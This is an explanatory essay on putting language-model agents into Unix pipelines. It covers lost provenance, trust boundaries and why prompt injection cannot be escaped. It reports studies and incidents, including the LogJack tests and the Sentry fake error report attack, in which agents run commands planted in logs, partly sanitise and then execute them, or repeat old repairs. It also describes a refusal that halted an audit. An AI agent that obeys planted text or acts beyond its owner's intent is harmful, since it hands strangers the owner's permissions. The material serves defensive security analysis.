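# Language Models in Unix Pipelines: Provenance, Trust Boundaries and Human Oversight

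## What does a Unix pipe carry, and what does it leave out?

On Unix and similar systems, including Linux and macOS, administrators do much of their work by joining small programs into a pipeline, where the output of each program, or stage, becomes the input of the next. For decades the stages were tools like `sort`, which puts lines in order whatever they contain. A stage can now also be a call to a large language model, which may act on a sentence in its input. Pipelines pass text along without any record of who wrote it, so a model with the rights of the machine's owner may act on a sentence written by a stranger.

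### How the programs fit together

A Unix program starts with three open channels. It reads from standard input, writes results to standard output, and writes error messages to standard error. Normally all three lead to the terminal, but the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) can redirect them. It can open a file and connect it to standard input, and the open file can then work as a capability, a reference that both names one resource and grants its use. The shell can also connect two programs directly. In `grep error app.log | sort`, the vertical bar creates a pipe between `grep` and `sort`. `grep` prints every line of `app.log` that contains "error", and `sort` sorts the lines it receives through the pipe.

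The Linux manual page *pipe(7)* describes a pipe as a one-way channel with a write end and a read end. On Linux it normally holds 65,536 bytes. A program that writes to a full pipe waits, and so does a program that reads from an empty one. This lets all the stages run at once without any of them managing the others. When every writer has closed its end, the reader gets an end-of-file and can finish.

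Stages can also communicate through files. If one program writes a file tonight and another reads it next week, the two still form a pipeline. A build system that runs each step when the files it needs have changed is also a pipeline. An advantage of files is that a person can open them between stages. In *Interpretable Context Methodology*, Van Clief and McDermott (2026) organise the work of AI agents this way, with numbered folders for the stages and plain text files that a person can read and correct before the next stage starts.

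When a program ends, it returns a number called the exit code, which is 0 for success and nonzero for failure. Scripts (files of shell commands) can use this code to choose what to run next. A shell normally reports only the exit code of a pipeline's last stage, so an early stage can fail without anyone noticing. Cron, the traditional scheduler, runs jobs from a table that each user can keep. In the format given by the Linux man-pages' *crontab(5)*, each job has five fields for minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week, followed by a command. A line that begins `5 0 * * *` runs its command at five past midnight every day, under the account of the user who owns the table. Cron mails any output to that user unless the command sends it to a file.

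### McIlroy's maxims and the appeal of plain text

McIlroy, Pinson and Tague (1978), in *UNIX Time-Sharing System*, recorded four maxims that had become common among Unix builders. Each program should do one thing well. Its output should be fit to become the input of another, "as yet unknown, program". Developers should try software early and throw away the clumsy parts, and they should build tools rather than use unskilled help. To follow the second maxim, programmers were advised to keep extraneous information out of the output, avoid rigid columns and binary formats for input, and not "insist on interactive input".

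In 1978, McIlroy and colleagues observed that free-format text was so common, even in data files, that text tools turned out to be useful for counting, collating and shuffling fields. People often add the broader principle that text streams are a universal interface. Van Clief and McDermott date that principle to 1978 as well, but its wording comes from a later summary.

If ten programs each had a private format, connecting any one to any other would take up to ninety converters. With lines of text as the common format, it takes none, and a new program that uses the same format will work with all ten. *PASH* (Vasilakis, Kallas and colleagues, 2021) describes a script that finds the highest temperature recorded in the United States in each of five years. It downloads an index of weather files, fetches and unpacks each file, extracts the temperatures, discards bogus readings, sorts the rest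 and keeps the top one. The core of the script has twelve stages and is 165 characters long, while a Java program for the last four stages alone takes 137 lines.

One stage of the same script, `cut -c 89-92`, keeps only four characters of each weather record, so the later stages receive a column of numbers with no station, date or file name. The last stage prints the year, but it takes the year from the script's loop because the data no longer contains it. If the answer looked wrong, the scientist could not tell from the output which station had reported it. This hardly matters for a maximum temperature, because the scientist can run the script again and check.

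### What does not go through

A pipe carries only bytes, which it delivers in the order it received them. It has no message boundaries, according to the Linux man-pages, so the division into lines is a convention between programs. When several programs write to the same pipe, Linux keeps each write of up to 4,096 bytes in one piece but may interleave longer ones, so a line read at the other end can contain fragments from two writers.

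The most important thing a pipe leaves out is provenance, the record of who or what a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. *PROV-DM*, a W3C standard for describing such records, gives their purpose as judging the data's quality, reliability or trustworthiness. A pipe has no place for this record, or for a date or access rights. A file has an owner and a set of permissions, which the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks when a program opens it. These don't travel with the contents into a pipe, which carries a line from a private key file the same way as a line from a public web page.

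Nothing in a pipe's stream marks a passage as data or as a command. The program at the read end alone determines whether to treat it as one or the other. For example, the installation command that Anthropic recommends for its coding tool on Linux and macOS downloads a script and pipes it into a shell, which executes it. A text viewer would only display the same bytes.

A program can write the missing facts into the text, and many do. Log lines, for example, usually begin with the time. But such a label is ordinary text, so anyone who can write to the stream can forge it, and a later command such as `cut` may remove it. The 1978 advice against extraneous output also discourages these labels, since a note about origins is clutter to a program that expects only numbers.

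In security engineering, a trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties with different rights, and where somebody should check them. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line drawn through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data assumed to be trustworthy on the other. The catalogue lists mixing the two in one data structure as a weakness, because programmers then find it easier to trust data that nobody has validated. In a pipeline, any vertical bar can be a trust boundary, but the syntax doesn't show which ones are. Untrusted input here means any text that someone outside the owner's control could have written or altered.

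### Every stage has its owner's rights

Although data loses its owner when it enters a pipe, each program in the pipeline still runs as a particular user. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, every process has numeric user and group IDs, which the kernel uses to decide what the process may access. A new process inherits copies of these IDs from the process that started it. Some special programs change their IDs as they start, but an ordinary stage has the IDs of the person or scheduled job that launched the pipeline.

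When an administrator runs `grep` on one log file, `grep` has the right to read every file the administrator can read, and to delete many of them. Such rights are called ambient authority, meaning that a program has them merely because of the user it runs as and can use them for any request, whoever made it. This was tolerable with `grep` because, bugs aside, it only searches text and contains no code for deleting a home directory. Its narrow function limited the harm it could do, even though its permissions did not. A language model with shell access has no such narrow function, and its next command depends on what it has just read.

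### A model in the chain

Developers usually add a model to a pipeline through a coding agent, a language model in a loop that can read files, run shell commands and call other tools. Anthropic's *Overview* of its agent, Claude Code, says it follows "the Unix philosophy" and includes an example that pipes the last 200 lines of an application log to the model and asks it to send a chat message if anything looks odd. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*, the guide to running its agent Codex from scripts, has nearly the same example, in which the model identifies the likely root cause and the shell saves the answer to a file. Both companies also suggest running their agents on a schedule.

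In such a headless run, a script starts the agent and nobody is at the terminal to answer questions. The agent then behaves much as McIlroy and colleagues wanted a tool to. In Anthropic's *Run Claude Code programmatically*, one command pipes in a build log and redirects the model's explanation to a text file. Codex sends progress messages to standard error and only its final answer to standard output, so the next stage receives a clean result. Claude Code exits with code 0 if the run succeeds, which lets a script check that the agent finished but not what influenced it.

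Under the rule "Don't insist on interactive input", an agent can't stop to ask before it runs a command, as it could at a terminal. The owner of a headless run has to decide beforehand what to allow, usually by listing the tools that the agent may use without asking. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in a headless run refuses any permission that no rule or program grants. Codex starts in a read-only sandbox, which stops it from changing files, though the owner can extend its access to the working folder or the whole machine. These cautious defaults also prevent an agent from making repairs, so anyone who wants a job that fixes things will loosen them in advance, for every future input.

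OpenAI says that when a script supplies both a prompt and piped text, Codex treats the prompt as the instruction and the piped text as context. But the guide also shows a script that pastes an instruction and 200 log lines into a single string and sends it as the prompt. In that case, the owner's instruction and the log are combined into one text before the agent starts.

This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model follows instructions in its input from someone who had no right to give them. The *prompt injection* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, attributes the weakness to joining untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, dates the term to 2022. It gives the example of a job applicant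 who hides a sentence in a CV, which the recruiter's screening model then obeys. The applicant can do this without access to the recruiter's system because, David C writes, current models "do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data in a prompt.

### A nightly job

Suppose a small company runs a web shop. Its administrator has an account named `deploy`, which can read the web server's error log, edit the server's settings and restart it. Every night at half past two, cron runs this script as `deploy`:

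```
tail -n 5000 /var/log/web/error.log |
  cut -d' ' -f6- | sed 's/client: [^,]*, //' |
  sort | uniq -c | sort -rn | head -n 200 |
  agent "Explain these errors. If a known repair applies, run it." > report.md
```

Here `agent` stands for any coding agent in a headless run, with permission to edit the settings and restart the server. A line in the log looks roughly like this:

```
2026/12/04 21:14:07 [error] 812#812: *5531 open() "/srv/www/old-price-list" failed (2: No such file or directory), client: 203.0.113.7, request: "GET /old-price-list HTTP/1.1"
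```

The server composed nearly all of the text. A visitor chose the words "old-price-list" by requesting a page with that name, and could have chosen others. The origin of those words becomes less clear in seven places.

1. The server writes the line. It received the request over a network connection from a known address, but it puts the visitor's words and its own into one sentence, with only quotation marks between them. As far as the file system is concerned, the server's account wrote everything. The address survives, though it identifies a machine and may say little about who composed the text.
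2. `tail` reads the last 5,000 lines. The file's name, owner and permissions stay behind, and bare bytes go on.
3. `cut` removes the date, the time and the connection number, and `sed` removes the visitor's address. The administrator had a good reason for this, since identical errors would otherwise never match.
4. `sort` destroys the order of events. `uniq -c` then merges identical lines from different visitors into one line with a count.
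5. The agent puts the administrator's request and the 200 remaining lines into the model's input. The request came from the script and the lines came through the pipe, and the model receives both as text.
6. The model writes its report. A visitor's words, perhaps paraphrased, now stand in a file that belongs to `deploy`, as part of the job's own findings.
7. The agent runs a repair command. The new process inherits the IDs of `deploy`, so the system's ordinary records will show that `deploy` restarted the server. They will not show which log line prompted it.

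No stage of the script malfunctions here. The script is fairly ordinary Unix housekeeping, and if a fixed program replaced `agent`, the script would print a list of common errors and stop.

### What counts as oversight

The administrator reads `report.md` each morning, but this may not amount to overseeing the job. In *NaSh*, a design for a shell that takes requests in plain English, Gyawali, Achalla and colleagues (2025) argue that a model makes commands easier to produce but their effects harder to inspect and undo, because the user is further from the logic that ran. If a model's script puts files in a distant folder, the user may not find out until long afterwards. Van Clief and McDermott are more hopeful, and hold that a workflow has nothing hidden in it if every intermediate result is a readable file. That is true of the text, but the administrator could open a file at every stage of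 the nightly job and, from the third stage on, still not know that two adjacent lines came from different people.

Meaningful human oversight will therefore mean that a person can see what is about to happen and at whose request, has the time and power to stop it, and catches bad actions at a rate that someone has measured. Without the last condition, an approval step that lets everything through would qualify. By this standard, the morning report is only a record. The administrator opens it hours after the repair command has run, and it contains only the model's own account of why.

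## Why can untrusted text not be escaped before a model reads it?

Programmers found a dependable fix for a similar problem in shells and databases long before language models. Suppose an employee of the web shop saves a document as `O'Brien report.txt`. The name is harmless, but a carelessly written script that handles it can delete the wrong file.

### One file name in a shell and a database

A cleanup script stores the name in a variable and runs this command:

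```
rm $name
```

The shell replaces `$name` with its value and splits the result at the space, so `rm`, which deletes files, receives two names, `O'Brien` and `report.txt`. It can't find the first, but if the folder also contains a `report.txt`, `rm` deletes that and leaves `O'Brien report.txt` in place. Whoever named the file has changed what the command acts on, though only the script's author should decide that.

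Double quotes fix this. With `rm "$name"`, the shell settles the structure of the command first and then fills in the value as a single argument, whatever spaces or punctuation it contains. However, `rm` still treats a name that begins with a hyphen as an option. Writing `rm -- "$name"` prevents this, because the two hyphens mark the end of the options.

Lists of files need another remedy. The `find` command can pipe file names to `xargs`, which builds commands from the text it reads. By default, `xargs` splits text at spaces and line breaks and treats an apostrophe as an opening quotation mark, so a file named `O'Brien.txt` makes it stop with an error. A Unix file name can contain any byte except the slash and the null byte. `find -print0` and `xargs -0` therefore separate names with null bytes, so no name can break the list.

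The same name also causes trouble in a database query that a program assembles as text:

```
SELECT owner FROM files WHERE name = 'O'Brien report.txt'
```

The apostrophe in the name ends the quoted value early, so the database tries to parse the rest as part of the query. Here that only causes an error, but an attacker could choose a value that changes what the query does, which is called SQL injection. A parameterised query has a placeholder, as in `WHERE name = ?`, and the program sends the value separately. The database parses the query with the placeholder in it, so the value can't change the query's structure.

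Programmers can also escape the text, which means rewriting it so that its special characters are treated as ordinary ones. In SQL, they double the apostrophe. This works because SQL's grammar specifies which characters can end a quoted value, and the database applies that grammar every time. Programmers still forget to escape text, but a reviewer can find the mistake by reading the code, and Perl has a mode that catches some cases automatically.

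### Instructions and data in one sequence

David C, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, describes SQL injection as one example of a recurring problem in which systems mishandle data and instructions. Language models have the same problem, but untrusted text can't be escaped for them because their input has no grammar that separates data from instructions.

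Software first converts a model's input into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or parts of words. From the whole sequence, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software developers, compares this to extending one long document. When an agent calls a tool, the result is added to that document as more text.

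In the nightly job, the administrator's request might take up fifteen tokens and the log lines several thousand, and the model processes them all together. `rm` receives its file name separately from the command, but a model receives instructions and data in a single input. It learns which passages to obey from examples in training, and no rule in the software enforces what it has learned.

To escape the log lines, a program would need to identify which parts could act as instructions. Any ordinary English sentence might, as might a translation of it, a hint, or a false error message that makes the wrong repair look sensible. A program that removed all of these would remove much of what the administrator wants explained.

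Better markings would not solve the whole problem, because a model can't explain an error unless the words of the error message affect its answer. `rm`, by contrast, can delete O'Brien's file without interpreting its name. The administrator wants the log to influence the explanation but not which commands the agent runs. Nothing inside a single model separates the two, although a developer can split the work between two models so that the one with the tools never reads the log.

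### Delimiters, role tags and ranking

The simplest substitute for escaping is to put delimiters, such as quotation marks or tags, around the untrusted text and tell the model that everything between them is data. A stranger who knows the closing tag can include it in the text and appear to end the data early. A script can prevent this by choosing a random tag for each run, but the model may still follow an instruction between the tags. *Agentic AI and Security* likewise says there is no guarantee that a model will respect a note such as "this is for information only".

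Model developers can also reserve special tokens as role tags, which mark where the developer's instructions, the user's request or a tool's result begins. If the software never produces these tokens from ordinary text, a stranger can't forge them the way they could forge a label in a pipe. But the tags only establish which channel a passage came through, and the model's training determines how much weight it gives them.

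Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by source, placing the developer's above the user's and giving third-party text no authority. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes doing this partly by training the model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, to resist attacks while still completing legitimate tasks. In tests where a user tried to override higher-ranking instructions, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of the time.

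Ranking works only if the sources arrive separately. When a script pastes the request and the log into one string, as in the Codex example, the whole string has the user's rank. The model may still infer from the wording that a log line is not a request, but it can't use rank to tell them apart.

### Classifiers that scan the input

A classifier here is a program trained to recognise text that looks like an injected instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes "probes", classifiers that inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. In Claude Code's auto mode, another classifier then checks the actions the model proposes and blocks those that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both.

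The benefit varies by task. In one set of coding tests, the probes reduced the share of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%. In tests where the model operated a graphical interface, the share was 0.07% with or without the probes. In browser tests, auto mode reduced the share from 2.64% to zero in 1,100 attempts. Even so, if the attempts were independent, a true success rate of one in 400 would produce no successes about 6% of the time.

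A classifier can stop familiar attacks and record what it stopped. But it is also a trained program, so it can miss an attack or block harmless text, such as a security bulletin that quotes one. A classifier that scans tool results may not check the nightly job's log lines, because the job pipes them in with the prompt.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes in *New prompt injection papers* how researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences based on prompting, training or filtering. When attackers could adapt to the defences, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

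### How well current models resist

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs public competitions in which people try to make agents leak data, destroy it or spend money without permission. It turned about 1,800 of the most widely effective attacks into a benchmark that covers coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

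| Model | Chance of success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

These figures date from September 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 came out in November. The comparison is also imperfect, because Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on and the Claude models without their defences against injection. A single injection attempt against Fable 5.1 had a 0.1% chance of success. Most of the model's failures involved graphical interfaces. In coding, which is closer to an agent's work in a pipeline, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 0.3%.

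OpenAI also runs its own tests with instructions hidden in third-party content. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Resistance also varies between models in the same family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that score alongside 99.99% for attacks by the user.

Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give false reassurance, and its coding tests support the warning. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it unchanged against newer models, with 200 attempts at each scenario. Against Fable 5.1, Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. A stronger version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, which fell to 12.80% with the probes on.

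Some of these results come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's service sends it requests in which a safety classifier detects certain cybersecurity content. Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses in the first Shade test, and all the successful attacks in both tests were against it. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself in the second test, and none of those attacks worked.

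This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered. The attacks that went to Opus 4.8 may have been more dangerous, and the tests don't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled them. The rate for the whole service matters more to a script's owner, who can't count on the model they chose to give every answer.

### What a low rate means over many runs

Suppose the web shop's administrator runs the log job every ten minutes instead of every night. That makes 144 runs a day and about 1,000 a week. A visitor who puts a new attack in the log before each run gets 1,000 attempts. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra implies a failure rate, *p*, of 0.21% per attack. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is:

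```
1 - (1 - p)^n  =  1 - 0.9979^1000  ≈  0.88
```

The visitor would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in the week, and would succeed about twice on average. That chance would fall to 1% only if the model failed at most once in 100,000 attacks.

Only runs that contain an attack count towards *n*. A job could run a million times on its owner's text while *n* stays at zero. But an attacker could send the same text to a thousand companies with similar jobs and reach a large *n* in one night.

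Real attempts aren't fully independent. In an older result reported by VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 99% by the 24th, but it was only 78.6% by the 200th, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, no attack on the same model succeeded in 200 attempts. An average rate can therefore overstate or understate the risk for a particular job, and the job's owner may not know which.

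### Whether to rely on trained resistance

There is a reasonable case for doing so. Resistance is improving quickly, and GPT-6 Astra's failure rate in OpenAI's tests is about one eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Owners benefit without redesigning their scripts, and an agent can still do work that needs both outside text and real authority, such as repairing a server. Willison, who is sceptical of this approach, accepts that a company like OpenAI can watch for new attacks across all its users and respond quickly.

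Anthropic adds that its testers have advantages that real attackers usually lack. Shade could train on the test scenarios, whereas an outsider doesn't know how a particular job is set up and is more likely to be detected after repeated attempts. But detection requires somebody to be watching, and in the nightly job, failed attacks would appear as strange requests in a log that the administrator has left to the agent to read.

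Willison objects that in security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. An error rate that would be excellent for random mistakes may be poor against someone who can keep trying. In *Principles for coding securely with LLMs*, Goedecke proposes assuming that anyone who can add text to the prompt has full control of the agent's tools. Under that assumption, the nightly job lets every visitor to the shop edit the server's settings and restart it.

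The case against relying on a model's trained resistance to prompt injection is stronger for headless runs with real authority. A programmer can check a parameterised query by reading it, and it will treat the next value the same way. Trained resistance has to be measured again whenever the model changes, and the measurements show only how often the tested attacks succeed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, David C advises defenders to concentrate on reducing the impact of prompt injection, since they may never eliminate it.

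Resistance still helps because the other defences are needed less often. It may even be enough when a successful attack would do little harm, for example when a model summarises a public web page and the summary triggers no action. An owner whose agent can change a server should decide in advance how much damage a single bad run can do.

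## What happens when a model reads logs that strangers can write to?

The error log in the web shop's nightly job includes words that visitors put in failed requests, although it looks like an internal document because it sits in a system folder that outsiders can't open. Applications often log what people type into forms, too. If a customer enters a name that the program can't handle, the error message usually includes the name so that a programmer can reproduce the fault.

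*Emerging threats*, a post by the document software company Nutrient, says that people once worried about planted log text mainly because it could confuse a human reader, break a program that processed the log, or hide an attack. A coding agent adds another danger because it may read the text and then run a command.

### A message in an access log

Even a successful request can put a stranger's text in a log. On 4 June 2026, someone visited a text-conversion tool on the website wal.sh and added a parameter called `llm` to the address. The tool ignores that parameter, and the server answered normally, but its access log records every request, so it kept the full address, including a short instruction meant for a language model.

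wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines* describes what happened when an agent searched the logs during a routine audit and came across the line. A safety filter flagged the text and the session ended in a refusal. The agent executed nothing, and wal.sh regards the refusal as a false positive, because the agent was only reading data that its owner wanted it to read.

Still, the refusal interrupted the audit. If the same thing happened in the nightly job, one visitor could stop the administrator from getting a report, perhaps on a night when the log also contained signs of a break-in.

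One of the remedies that wal.sh suggests is to give the agent only the structured parts of a log, such as status codes. For an access log in the usual format, this command would do it:

```
grep -oE '" [1-5][0-9]{2} ' access.log | sort | uniq -c
```

The pipeline counts the server's responses by code, such as 200 for success and 404 for a missing page. `grep` passes on only a quotation mark, three digits and the spaces around them. A visitor could still distort the count by typing something that looks like a code, but couldn't get a sentence through to the agent. The output shows how many requests failed but not which pages they were for, so the agent can't do much to explain the failures.

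### LogJack's test of eight models

An agent that repairs servers needs the full text of the errors. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested how eight models behaved when an attacker had written some of that text. Shah, an independent researcher, wrote 42 pieces of text and stored them in real Amazon cloud services, surrounded by realistic log content. Of these, 17 were in application logs, eight in error reports, eight in the output of automated software builds, six in logs from small cloud functions and three in records of account activity.

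Of the 42 texts, 26 contained a planted command that would widen someone's access rights, leak data, change settings or create new resources. Six more were meant to achieve remote code execution, which means running a program of the attacker's choice on the machine. The other ten were controls with ordinary errors and no attack. Some attacks were crude and contained an explicit claim to be overriding the system. Others imitated a normal error message followed by a company repair procedure with an invented reference number.

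Each model had three tools for reading data and two for running commands. The command tools intercepted everything, so no command took effect, and the test ended at the first one that Shah's software classed as dangerous. Shah used three prompts:

- The "active" prompt described the model as a debugging assistant that could run commands to investigate and fix problems.
- The "passive" prompt added that it should report its findings and not execute any fixes.
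- The "encouraged" prompt told it to execute a fix directly whenever it identified one.

Shah ran the 32 attacks five times with each combination of model and prompt, for 160 trials per combination and 3,840 in total. In the table, a model "ran the planted command" if its first dangerous command matched the attacker's word for word. All figures are percentages of trials, and they come from the active prompt unless the heading indicates otherwise.

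| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Detected the injection | Ran the planted command under the passive prompt | Ran a dangerous command on benign logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 88.1 | 6.2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 62.5 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 2 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 41.2 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6 | 57.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 4 |
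| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 42.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 80.0 | 0.6 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 71.9 | 0.0 | 0 |

With the passive prompt, every model except Llama almost stopped running planted commands, and none ran a dangerous command on a benign log. Urging the models to act had much less effect. Across all eight models, the six remote-code attacks succeeded in 108 of 240 trials with the active prompt, 114 with the encouraged prompt and 8 with the passive one. Apparently, the prompt only had to mention that the model could fix things for many of these attacks to succeed. The nightly job's prompt goes further and tells the agent to run any known repair that applies.

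An agent can do damage without an attacker, for example by repeating an emergency repair that an administrator logged last month and doesn't want run again. Some of the benign logs described old incidents and listed completed repairs, to test whether a model would carry them out again. Llama ran a dangerous command in 22 of 50 trials on benign logs. Opus 4.6 did so in 9 of 50, a slightly higher rate than in its trials with attacks.

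### Why models that detected an attack still ran dangerous commands

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 detected most of the injections, but each still ran dangerous commands in more than 15% of trials. Sonnet never copied the attacker's command, but in 31 trials it ran dangerous commands of its own while investigating or repairing the supposed fault. It ran none on the benign logs, so the planted text probably influenced it.

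A likely reason is that a planted log entry contains both a false diagnosis and a recommended command. Suppose the diagnosis is that a service has lost its access rights, and the command would grant very broad ones. A model can flag the command as suspicious and refuse to run it, yet still believe that the rights are missing. Because it still has to fix the problem, it then writes a different command that changes access rights.

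Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised one log entry as suspicious and removed the web address to which the command in it would have sent data. It then ran the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a production system. Shah calls this behaviour "sanitize and execute".

How often models detected an attack also depended on how it was disguised. GPT-4o resisted a crude attack in all five trials and followed one with an invented procedure number in all five. Devstral's output justified running a planted command on the grounds that "the resolution is documented in the logs", which would be a good reason if the company's engineers, rather than an attacker, had written the entry.

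### Commercial filters and log formatting

Shah also sent the text to four products that are supposed to detect prompt injection. The products only recorded their verdicts, so they didn't affect what the models read. Amazon's doesn't inspect the results of tool calls, so it couldn't detect any of the attacks. Microsoft's detected only the most obvious of the 32 attacks, and Google's detected none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI detected one attack and also flagged a benign log.

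According to Shah, the same attacks set off the filters when sent without the log formatting. *LogJack* attributes this to developers training such filters on blunt phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions, whereas timestamps, service names and procedure numbers make an attack look like routine maintenance. This is plausible, although the harmless text around each attack may also have diluted it. Checking the commands that a model proposed worked somewhat better, because dangerous commands have more recognisable patterns. Shah reported the results to Google, which replied that its rewards for reported vulnerabilities did not cover such bypasses.

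### How far LogJack's figures go

The study has one author, Shah, who wrote the attacks, judged their difficulty and decided which patterns counted as dangerous. Shah acknowledges that nobody validated those patterns, so some of the 31 Sonnet commands counted as dangerous may have been reasonable steps in an investigation. Because the tools intercepted every command, the study can't show how many would have worked. The agent could also propose any command, and a company might restrict its own agent more tightly.

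The attacks' zero success rate against Sonnet is less certain than it looks. Shah calculates that the true rate could be as high as 2.3%, but treats the 160 trials as independent when they were 32 attacks run five times each. Counting each attack once would raise the upper limit to about 11%. Shah also did not adapt the attacks to the models that resisted them, as a determined attacker would.

On the other hand, Shah ran the tests on 9 and 10 April 2026, and several developers have since released much more resistant models. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate of 0.21% in OpenAI's own injection tests is far below most of the rates in the table. But a script keeps calling the model its owner chose until somebody changes it, and an old open-weight model such as Llama 3.3 costs little to run. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the best current models, but a better guide to scripts that nobody has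 updated.

### From a fake error report to a developer's computer

*LogJack* placed its attacks directly in the test data. In June 2026, Tenet Security, which sells security for AI agents, showed how an outsider could deliver an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software.

Many of those reports come from code in visitors' browsers. To send one, the browser needs a key called a Data Source Name (DSN), which the website includes in its JavaScript, where anyone can copy it. Sentry's documentation treats this as safe because the key only lets its holder submit reports, not read them. That was a reasonable design when the worst outcome seemed to be a developer wasting time on a fake error.

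Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) shows how a fake error report sent with the public key can lead an agent to run an attacker's command on a developer's computer. The attacker includes the command in a section of the report styled like Sentry's own advice on how to resolve the error. Sentry stores the report with the genuine ones. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetches them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside services, and runs the command with the developer's permissions. In Tenet's tests, the command downloaded and ran a package that Tenet controlled. A malicious package could have read the passwords and access keys that developers often keep in environment variables, which are settings that programs inherit from the shell.

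The agent is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The attacker can only submit an error report, but the agent can do whatever the developer can. Tenet points out that firewalls and similar controls don't block the attack, because the company has authorised each step.

Tenet says it found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys and saw more than 100 agents act on its fake errors. The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, named after Tenet's term for the technique, reports an 85% success rate in controlled tests against Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, but doesn't give the number of attempts or separate results for each agent. Anyone can send a fake error report to an organisation with an exposed key, and most websites that use Sentry in the browser expose one. The attack works only if a developer at the organisation also connects an agent to Sentry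 and lets it run commands. The 85% applies to agents in Tenet's tests, so multiplying it by 2,388 wouldn't give the number of likely victims.

*Every Step Was Authorized* (2026), an account by the consultancy Propelex, attributes the failures to agents that paused to ask for confirmation. If so, the outcome depended on the developer's permission settings, and anyone who had approved such commands in advance, as the owner of a headless run might, would have removed the pause.

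According to The Next Web, telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not prevent the attack. The agents had to work out which data was untrusted, and the fake report looked like advice from Sentry. In *LogJack*, Shah's simple passive prompt did stop nearly all the planted commands. That prompt ruled out a type of action, so a model could follow it without knowing who had written any of the text.

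### Sentry's response

Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, which it called "technically not defensible", according to The Hacker News (2026). It added a filter that blocks one specific string. VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* reports that Sentry left the wider problem to model developers.

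Sentry has a point that the problem is hard to solve. Nutrient explains that digital signatures wouldn't help, because an attacker can also get whatever a browser uses to sign a report. A website can restrict which domains may send reports, but a script running outside the browser can bypass the restriction. A filter for one string will miss the same request worded differently.

However, this only shows that Sentry can't keep fake reports out. It could still mark the parts of a report that came from outside before passing it to an agent. Nutrient asks monitoring services to do this, and asks the makers of agent software to preserve the marking when they turn the report into a model's input. Tenet concludes that the agent's runtime is the only place left to catch the attack. Its test results may well be sound, but that conclusion favours the kind of product it sells. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered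 the company's launch on 17 June, eight days after the date on Tenet's report.

### Whether real attackers have used it

PointGuard AI's *Agentjacking Shows Coding Agents Can Take the Bait* describes the technique as a demonstrated attack pattern, not a reported mass breach. Nutrient's experience is the closest thing to a documented attack.

On 3 June 2026, Nutrient's monitoring channel began showing alerts about a supposed fault in Sentry's software. The alerts recommended a diagnostic package whose publisher's name differed by one letter from Sentry's, and included labels that seemed to give an agent permission to run it. An engineer found it odd that a web search returned nothing about the error, and asked his coding agent to look into it. The agent said the package looked like an imitation and told him not to run it. Nutrient's security team then analyzed the package without running it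 and found that it would have sent out every environment variable on the machine.

Nutrient blames a "threat actor". The package labelled its traffic as a responsible-disclosure scan by Tenet, but Nutrient considers the label fake. OSV's *MAL-2026-5563* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also treats the label as fake. It describes a closely related package that used the same server.

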